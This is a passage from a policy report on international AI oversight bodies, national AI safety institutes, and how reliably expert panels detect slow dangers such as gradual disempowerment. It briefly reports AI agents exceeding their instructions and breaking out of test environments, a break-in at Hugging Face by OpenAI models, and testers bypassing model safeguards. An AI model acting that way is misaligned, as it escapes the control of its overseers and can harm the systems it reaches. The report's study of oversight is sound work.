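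| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Yearly | January 2025 and February 2026 | About every six or seven years |
| In between | Thematic briefs | "Key Updates" in October and November 2025 | Special reports |
| Scope | Non-military AI, including its benefits | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Final say on wording | The panel's members | The chair and the writers | Governments approve the summary line by line |

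The two AI reports are not fully independent, because the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several central claims. One is the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who wait for good evidence may find that it arrives too late to act on. The *International AI Safety Report*, the older of the two, is somewhat more direct about the loss of influence. Its 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, treats risks to human autonomy as a separate subject and discusses early evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages people to trust its output without enough scrutiny.

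A cycle as long as the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. The UN panel's report is already out of date in some respects. To illustrate the danger of political persuasion, it cites a laboratory study in which a chatbot moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. In November, Velez and colleagues published their much more reassuring result on eight weeks of covert persuasion. Short updates like those of the *International AI Safety Report* can add such evidence within months.

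Speed also leads to mistakes. The UN panel's executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The error is harmless, but an opponent could cite it as a reason to distrust the panel. An IPCC summary has so many reviewers that such a mistake would be less likely to survive.

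The IPCC's line-by-line approval also has a political benefit, because a government whose delegates have accepted a sentence can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. No government has accepted any of the UN panel's report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the UN. But approval by consensus would give each government a say over every line, and the United States, which opposed the panel's appointment, could have bargained over the passages on American companies. The UN panel's arrangement is probably better for a subject that changes as fast as AI, at least until governments are more willing to agree.

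All three bodies avoid prescribing policy, so governments with opposite views can use the same facts, and scientists don't have to decide how much risk a society should accept. If the panel had called for a ban on automated benefit decisions, for example, ministers who disagreed would have had a reason to question its science as well. The disadvantage is that somebody else has to turn the finding into a proposed rule, and the resolution doesn't assign that job to anyone. The panel can show that human approval often fails, but a ministry or parliament still has to work out what should replace it.

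### Proposals for something closer to an alarm

In autumn 2026 several governments began to ask for more than assessments. Finland and Norway led a September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

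The last power would be a real trigger. Suppose governments agreed on a threshold for models that can break into well-defended computer networks without help. Once evaluators confirmed that a model had reached it, the institution would call the governments together. The governments would still decide what to do, because the text gives the institution no power to stop a model or amend a law. The text also leaves open who would confirm the result and whether governments would have to attend.

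The thresholds concern what models can do, so they would not cover the case of the benefits ministries, where a fairly ordinary model could cause the problem. The appeal doesn't include a threshold for use, but governments could add one, such as the point at which a country can no longer pay benefits without a foreign AI supplier.

Within four days, the number of participating countries had risen to 26, not including the United States or China (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). Supporters have since made pledges but have not created an institution. In Paris on 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). Norway will make the safety of the most advanced AI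 its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

Canada signed the appeal and has also proposed a "technology stability board". Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said it would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). That would give governments earlier notice than an annual report can. Solomon did not say whether the board could block a release, or what a developer would have to do after a bad result.

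Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair, as a model. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the board in 2009 after the financial crisis to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and coordinate new standards. Its decisions aren't binding, but its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so its warnings go directly to authorities that can change the rules at home. This may be the most valuable part of Carney's comparison, because the UN panel has no such connection to the authorities that write AI rules. A board that only tested AI models would also lack that connection.

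Either body would need the participation of the United States and China, where companies build almost all the leading models. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI while the September appeal was gathering support (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Carney raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November. The Canadian account of the meeting says the two agreed to strengthen cooperation but names no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Without American or Chinese participation, the board would have to rely on developers in those countries to submit their models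 voluntarily.

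## AI safety institutes as technical advisers

Several national AI safety institutes already test AI models before release, as the technology stability board proposed by Canada would. Their staff run the tests themselves, so they produce evidence that the UN panel can only read about and that the EU panel may have to request through the AI Office. An institute could learn, weeks before a model goes on sale, that the model can break into a bank's network. The government that the institute advises would then decide whether to change any rules.

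### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute that November. Its staff studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

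The government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but there is still no statute that gives it powers over AI companies, so it cannot legally make them share their models. It relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

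The UK's AI Security Institute belonged to the science department until July 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then dismantled the department and gave responsibility for the institute to a new AI Taskforce that reports directly to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Few expert bodies are this close to a head of government. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

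The UK's AI Security Institute builds up evidence to inform government decisions, the minister for AI said in a parliamentary answer (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). It doesn't write rules, and its published trends report "is not intended to make policy recommendations" (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The UN panel works under a similar restriction, but the General Assembly imposed it by resolution. The British institute's directors can be more direct when they write to the prime minister.

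### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American centre, previously known as CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which can rename or redirect it without asking Congress. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about three years, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Its access to models also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover tests both before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards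 and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions to find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the ordinary version may refuse to answer. Some tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

In June, President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House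 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The centre helps to develop best practices, which companies are free to ignore. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear political staff could alter or mute the findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

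### Korea, Singapore and the network

South Korea has gone further by writing its safety institute's tasks into law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute under the science minister, and its tasks include research on both safety policy and evaluation methods. This gives the institute a legal basis for studying whether a rule still works. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess their models' risks themselves, but they report the results to the minister rather than to the institute.

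A research centre at Nanyang Technological University serves as Singapore's national AI safety institute. University researchers may find it easier than civil servants to publish an unwelcome result, but they too need companies to cooperate to test an unreleased model.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods and run joint tests. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which makes it easier to compare results from different countries. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's meeting in July 2026 (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*,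 2026).

Such a network could be very useful in the benefits ministries case, which needs comparable figures from several countries. But its members have so far concentrated on measuring models, and they would first have to agree to measure what officials do. The network can't give its members orders or change any country's law.

### From a test to the prime minister

An institute's findings usually start with a company giving it access to an unreleased model. Staff test the model and tell the developer about any weaknesses so that it can fix them. The institute also shares the results with ministers and later publishes some of them.

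In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, which interested many other governments, according to Reuters. Before the public launch of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, the testers also found ways round their safeguards. Some of these could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances. A member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic released the models anyway and asked for a legal power to delay such launches, in an exchange that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This example alone is not enough to justify that power, because the institute had found some way round the safeguards of every system covered by its trends report. A rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would have kept all of them off the market.

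The institute has also measured how fast models are improving at cyberattacks. In May it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold a year. The minister for AI cited this figure to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also described AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. The institute had reported one of these incidents itself, so even professional testers can have trouble keeping an agent within bounds.

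In May the AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how people's ability to audit and monitor AI could get worse, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In December the institute warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

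The next day Burnham read two passages of the letter to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The head of government responded within a day to a warning signed by two people, and a qualified alert in the EU would rarely get a response that quickly.

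Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four international "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. The other three are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from people who would misuse it. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but did not oblige them to accept it. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

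The letter was one of several influences. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and had been talking to the heads of AI companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, said the guardrails echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

By early December the British warnings had not changed any law. On 12 October the government had promised to explore stronger protection against loss of control through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to look at how to identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ministers had introduced that bill in 2025, before most of these findings existed. The institute's warnings therefore moved quickly through the first four steps of the argument, from detection to response,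 then slowed to the usual pace of legislation. Leung seems to have expected this. She told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

### Do the institutes look for disempowerment?

AI safety institutes serve in part as technical advisers, and the British institute fills this role much more than the American one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence as major areas of the British institute's testing. Of these, only human influence is mainly about AI's effects on its users.

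Persuasion is the best-studied part of that work. In December 2025 the institute and the University of Oxford published a study of how chatbots change political opinions, which Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) presented in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the June 2026 follow-up, which compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Donating is a behaviour, so this result is harder to dismiss than a shift in questionnaire answers. But officials can lose their influence without being persuaded of anything.

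The study does not appear to have led to a new rule. The measures ministers announced in October and November mostly concern cyberattacks, incidents and loss of control. Persuasion does not cause incidents that, like a break-in, force a minister to explain himself to Parliament.

The AI Security Institute has also studied emotional reliance on AI. It reported that a third of participants in a British survey had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and about one in 25 did so daily. Another team built a test of whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when users ask, covering text and speech in five languages. These studies are useful mainly for protecting individuals.

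The trends report's findings on AI agents are its most relevant to gradual disempowerment. The institute found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. This is evidence about what people hand over to AI, which Kulveit and colleagues wanted someone to track. It would be more informative as a regular series that covered courts and government offices as well as finance and reported how often people overrule the agents.

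The American centre's published agreements are about national security. Its testers look for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so a model that made benefits officials unnecessary would probably pass their tests.

An AI safety institute with few technical staff may reasonably prioritize the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen over the risk that a ministry declines. Such a pathogen could kill many people within months, and the institute can test the model in a laboratory and tell its developer what to fix. A ministry declines over years, and no single developer could reverse the decline. But the institute may then leave that decline unexamined for as long as it has urgent threats, such as cyberattacks, to deal with.

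In November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits, and its speed suggested that AI tools had helped. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of what the rest of government could learn from it, and a check of every department's cyber defences. None of these measures would have followed if people had been approving an AI assistant's proposals out of habit.

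The institute could fill much of this gap without any help from AI companies. It already runs large experiments with human participants, and a prime minister could ask the department to let it plant errors in officials' queues. Seven months of data on how many errors the officials caught would be better evidence about disempowerment than another test of an unreleased model.

### What access is worth

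The main argument for relying on institutes is that they can detect dangers earlier than anyone else outside the companies. Academics usually get a model when the public does, and the weaknesses found in Mythos and Fable 5 before launch show the value of early access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the British institute's work invaluable. But the committee also lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

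In September, Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and by 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The interruption was short, but another government caused it, and the British could do little except negotiate.

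A statutory power would help less than it seems. The committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU's AI Office can demand access under threat of a fine. But a company facing opposite demands from the British and American governments might delay its British launch, which would leave British testers still waiting for the model.

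Even without access to closed models, the institute can test models whose weights are public, as anyone can. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of half a year could be disastrous when the danger is a cyberattack, but it hardly matters when the danger is a loss of influence that takes five years. The objection about access is therefore much weaker for gradual disempowerment than for the dangers the institutes study most.

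Changes of mandate are a more serious problem for that kind of work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A minister told Parliament that the institute focused on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on free speech or deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Concern about AI escaping human control continued under the new name. In his letter on the change, Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the *International AI Safety Report* on risks that come from the models themselves. The research on persuasion and emotional reliance also continued, and most of it appeared after the change.

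The American centre changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from its name, told it to concentrate on national security, and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An adviser with that last task is badly placed to report that a rule is too weak. The centre later made matters worse when it stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

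A body inside government may also warn only in private. Some secrecy is necessary, since companies would be unlikely to hand over a model without safeguards if the results were published immediately. Private advice can also be franker. The four-page British letter became public within a day, which is a good answer to the concern about private warnings, but Burnham had to ask for its publication. A prime minister who disliked the message could have withheld it.

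Parliament had few ways to find out by itself. According to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which Byrne chairs, the committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and its request went unconfirmed for almost two months. AI agents were breaking out of their test environments during that time.

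## How reliably a panel can detect a new danger

Even with good access to models and records, experts can misread the evidence and either miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. A reliable panel has to keep the rates of both mistakes low. Avoiding only one is easy, because a panel could prevent false alarms by never sending an alert, or miss very little by passing on every member's worries.

### Misses, false alarms and rare dangers

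Suppose a panel tracks how often benefits officials reject their AI assistants' proposals, and warns the government when a ministry's rejections fall by half within a year. Some ministries will trigger a warning only because their assistant has improved. In others, officials will have stopped checking properly, but rejections will have fallen by only a third, so the panel will not warn about them. Warning at a third would catch those ministries, but it would also flag more ministries whose assistants had improved. To reduce both mistakes, the panel needs better evidence, such as how many deliberately planted errors the officials catch.

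The reliability of an alert also depends on how rare real dangers are. Suppose a panel considers 1,000 concerns, of which 50 are real. If it flags 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the rest, it sends 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Only about a third of its alerts are right, even though it has judged 90 per cent of the concerns correctly.

A stricter panel might flag 60 per cent of the real dangers and 2 per cent of the rest. Of its 49 alerts, 30 would be right, but it would miss 20 real dangers, compared with 5 for the lenient panel. The lenient panel catches 15 more dangers and raises 76 more false alarms, so it does less harm overall if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

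For a qualified alert, this condition seems easy to meet. A false alert takes up a few weeks of the AI Office's time and perhaps some of a developer's, while a missed danger could affect the whole EU. But the AI Office has few staff, and after 95 false alerts, officials might read the next one less carefully.

### Thirty-one votes out of sixty

A qualified alert needs the votes of 31 of the panel's 60 members. In a simplified case where members judge independently and each has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a certain danger, the alert passes about 4 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it passes about 93 per cent of the time.

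Majority voting exaggerates whatever the typical member is inclined to think, which protects well against false alarms. If each member has a 0.3 probability of mistaking a harmless development for a danger, the panel will almost never vote to issue an alert about it. But a new danger may at first be visible only to the few people who work closest to it, and majority voting then makes the panel much less likely to detect it than a single member picked at random.

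If only 50 members take part and 31 votes are still needed, the chance of passing an alert falls from 93 per cent to about 45 per cent. With 40 members it falls to about 2 per cent, because more than three quarters of them would have to agree. If an alert needed only a majority of those voting, the same 40 members would pass it about 87 per cent of the time. If the panel instead counted the 20 absent members as in favour, an alert would pass about 96 per cent of the time, even if each of the other 40 had only a 0.4 probability of recognising the danger.

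The panel could catch more of the dangers that are hard to recognise if an alert needed only 20 votes, which is already enough to authorise a request for a company's documents. With all 60 members voting, a danger that each member recognises with probability 0.4 would then trigger an alert about 88 per cent of the time. A harmless development that each member mistakes for a danger with probability 0.3 would also trigger one about a third of the time.

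### The jury theorem and its weak point

The mathematics behind these figures goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they judge independently, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, which almost always lands on the true side more than half the time if it is tossed often enough.

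If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is even more likely to be wrong. An even bigger problem is the assumption that members judge independently, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same report, used the same tests or learned the same theory. If the report is misleading, many of them may make the same mistake.

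Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reliability of a very large group approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If studies of how people rely on AI were misleading about three dangers in ten and helpful about the other seven, even a panel of six thousand would be wrong about roughly three in ten.

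A simple formula shows how much shared judgement can cost. It follows from the mathematics in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, but applies to people as well. If N members vote and the correlation between any two votes is ρ, the group is worth about as much as this number of independent members:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 when the votes are independent and 1 when everyone always votes the same way. For a panel of 60 that needs 31 votes, it has roughly these effects:

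| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent members | Alert passes if each recognises the danger with probability 0.6 | Alert passes if the probability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 93% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 71% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 63% | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between members' judgements removes most of the benefit of having sixty members, and with a stronger correlation, the majority is little better than one expert. Adding members would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 even an infinitely large panel is equivalent to only 3.3 independent people. The last column shows that shared judgement can also make an alert about a difficult danger more likely, because members tend to see the danger or miss it together. For the same reason, the panel loses its protection against false alarms.

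These figures are only a guide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that groups with the same correlation can differ greatly in accuracy, depending on who influences whom. In one classic model, every member copies an opinion leader some of the time, which limits the accuracy of even a huge group. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses this kind of influence in ordinary measures of correlation. In the simplest case, where the leader is as reliable as everyone else, the correlation is the square of the probability that a member copies the leader. Sixty members who each copied such a leader a third of the time would be worth about eight independent members.

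Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who influence each other before a referendum. Networks where a few people had very many connections produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks where people mostly influenced their neighbours. A panel could apply this by having its members write down their judgements before hearing from its most famous member. Discussion is still worth keeping because it lets members share evidence that only some of them have, which makes their votes more alike but bases each vote on more information.

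### The same people on several bodies

The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, as a member of the EU panel too. He has one vote in sixty there, but his reputation may matter more than his vote if colleagues who know less about a subject tend to follow his view.

The bodies may share members because few people understand both the most capable models and the research on their risks. It would be odd to exclude one of these experts from a body in Brussels because they already serve on one in New York. A member of several bodies can also pass a concern from one to another within days. But the overlap may lead the bodies to repeat each other's mistakes, while governments think they are hearing several independent opinions.

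In the earlier example with 1,000 concerns, an alert from one panel was right about a third of the time. If a second, equally reliable panel examined the same concern independently and also flagged it, the chance that the danger was real would rise to 81 per cent. If the second panel adopted the first's conclusion, the chance would still be about a third. Overlap between panels is therefore more useful for spreading a warning than for confirming it, and a minister who receives matching warnings should ask whether they rest on different data.

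The panel's range of disciplines poses a similar problem. The European Commission's regulation on the panel asks for expertise across disciplines, including, "as appropriate", fundamental rights, equality and the sectors that use AI. Most members are academics, and the others work in research organisations, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector, but their expertise is mostly technical. That suits them to assessing an AI that breaks into computer networks, and adding members who know little about the subject could make the majority less accurate. But they could all miss the danger in a ministry whose officials no longer check an AI's output, because sixty people who mostly study models may all look for the fault in the model.

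Drawing a panel's members from many countries helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they judge independently. Members from thirty countries may know how thirty different benefits systems work, which would help a great deal in the ministries case. But they may also have read the same papers and used the same tests, in which case their different nationalities add little independence.

Panel members have to update their declarations of interest whenever their circumstances change, so the public can find out if someone has started advising an AI company. But nobody has to declare that they trained in the same laboratory as five other members or that they share an assumption about how AI will develop. Either could lead members with no financial conflicts to make the same mistake.

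### How well experts foresaw AI progress

Nobody has a record of how many AI dangers the official panels have detected or missed. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of AI progress. Predicting a capability is different from recognising a danger, but experts who don't expect a capability for ten years have little reason to look for its harms now.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened and shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

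| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, which is some support for appointing specialists, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

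The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is roughly what the jury theorem implies when people share assumptions, because pooling their answers cancels individual mistakes but leaves shared ones. A panel that watches for new dangers should therefore compare its members' opinions with simple trend lines, and ask for reasons when the two differ.

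Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, where the actual result was 40.7 per cent. On simple computer tasks, the forecasters expected 60 per cent and the best system reached 72.6 per cent. They missed by a wide margin on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 per cent and the result was 82 per cent. A panel that relied on this forecast would have underestimated AI's ability in cybersecurity, the field where the most prominent incidents of 2026 took place.

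The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that the median expert expected in eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

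The same panel had answered a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The question, recorded in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, asked for the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert forecast as 60 per cent by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. An early success can't refute a 60 per cent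 forecast, but people who saw a 40 per cent chance that no problem would fall to AI by 2040 were probably not preparing for it to happen in 2026.

Experts do worst on the most general question, when AI will match people in every area. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a long-standing tendency to predict that this is about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year of the survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which was still about two decades away. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, assuming it happens this century, and its superforecasters gave 2047.

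Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, they mostly moved their forecast dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it closer again. This could be a sensible response to the same new models, and it doesn't show that anyone copied anyone else. But this kind of correlation makes sixty opinions much less informative than sixty independent ones.

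Experts still disagree considerably. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a hard programming test, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60 per cent of it by 2030. If such a minority were right about a danger, neither the median nor a vote that needed 31 of 60 would show its warning. A panel could reduce this problem by publishing the spread of its members' estimates along with the majority view.

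The 2022 tournament gives little support for choosing panel members by their forecasting record when the danger is slow. Participants who were more accurate on short-term questions didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and nobody can yet say which of those long-term estimates are right. A good record of forecasting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about the gradual loss of human influence.

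### How common are false alarms?

A review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) found only four regulatory false alarms among 88 cases in which critics had alleged that cautious regulators were wasting money on imaginary risks, a common warning from companies. The four were the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears about food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease. Most of the 88 cases were real risks, unresolved questions, alarms that had never led to regulation, or situations in which reducing one risk had increased another.

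The figures come from an earlier study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for alleged overreactions and interviewed experts on regulation and the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before proof is complete. The study is good evidence that people who complain of overreaction are often wrong, or at least premature.

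The study's figure of 4 false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often warnings are false. Its cases came from a list of complaints rather than a random sample of warnings, and it counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated in response. It therefore left out any false warning that officials ignored, although that warning would still be an error by the panel that sent it. The result is compatible with the invented panel whose alerts are wrong two times in three, provided that officials reject most of the bad alerts before they make a rule.

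The Environment Agency concludes that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and that they are rare compared with misses. This is a convincing reason to investigate a warning, since investigating costs little, but a less convincing reason to change a law. The four false alarms did mostly economic harm, but the 1976 response to swine flu also led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. A rule that forced ministries to abandon AI assistants could likewise harm claimants if the assistants had been making better decisions than tired officials.

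### Why slow harms are harder to detect

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had a victim and a date, so the members of any panel could start from the same event. A slow harm may never produce such an event, and it can then take a long time to establish that anything is wrong, as the Environment Agency's case of leaded petrol shows. Experts warned of the likely effects on health in 1925, when companies were starting to sell the fuel widely in the United States. For several decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry and scientists it paid.

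The industry maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. Since nearly everyone had been exposed, comparing one driver with another could not settle the matter. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists found a baseline from before the industrial revolution and showed that lead levels had been hundreds of times lower then. For the benefits ministries, the equivalent baseline would be the number of errors officials caught, and the number of claims they could decide unaided, before the assistants arrived. If nobody recorded this, later experts could argue for years about whether an official who catches one error in twenty has lost a skill or never had it.

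Shared assumptions are especially harmful when no obvious event contradicts them. In Minamata, Japan, a chemical company released methylmercury into the bay and poisoned people who ate the fish. Doctors at first didn't see that it was also harming unborn children, because the medical consensus was that methylmercury couldn't cross the placenta. More doctors with the same training would not have helped. A panel on AI could make a similar mistake if its members all assumed that the human who signed a decision had also made it.

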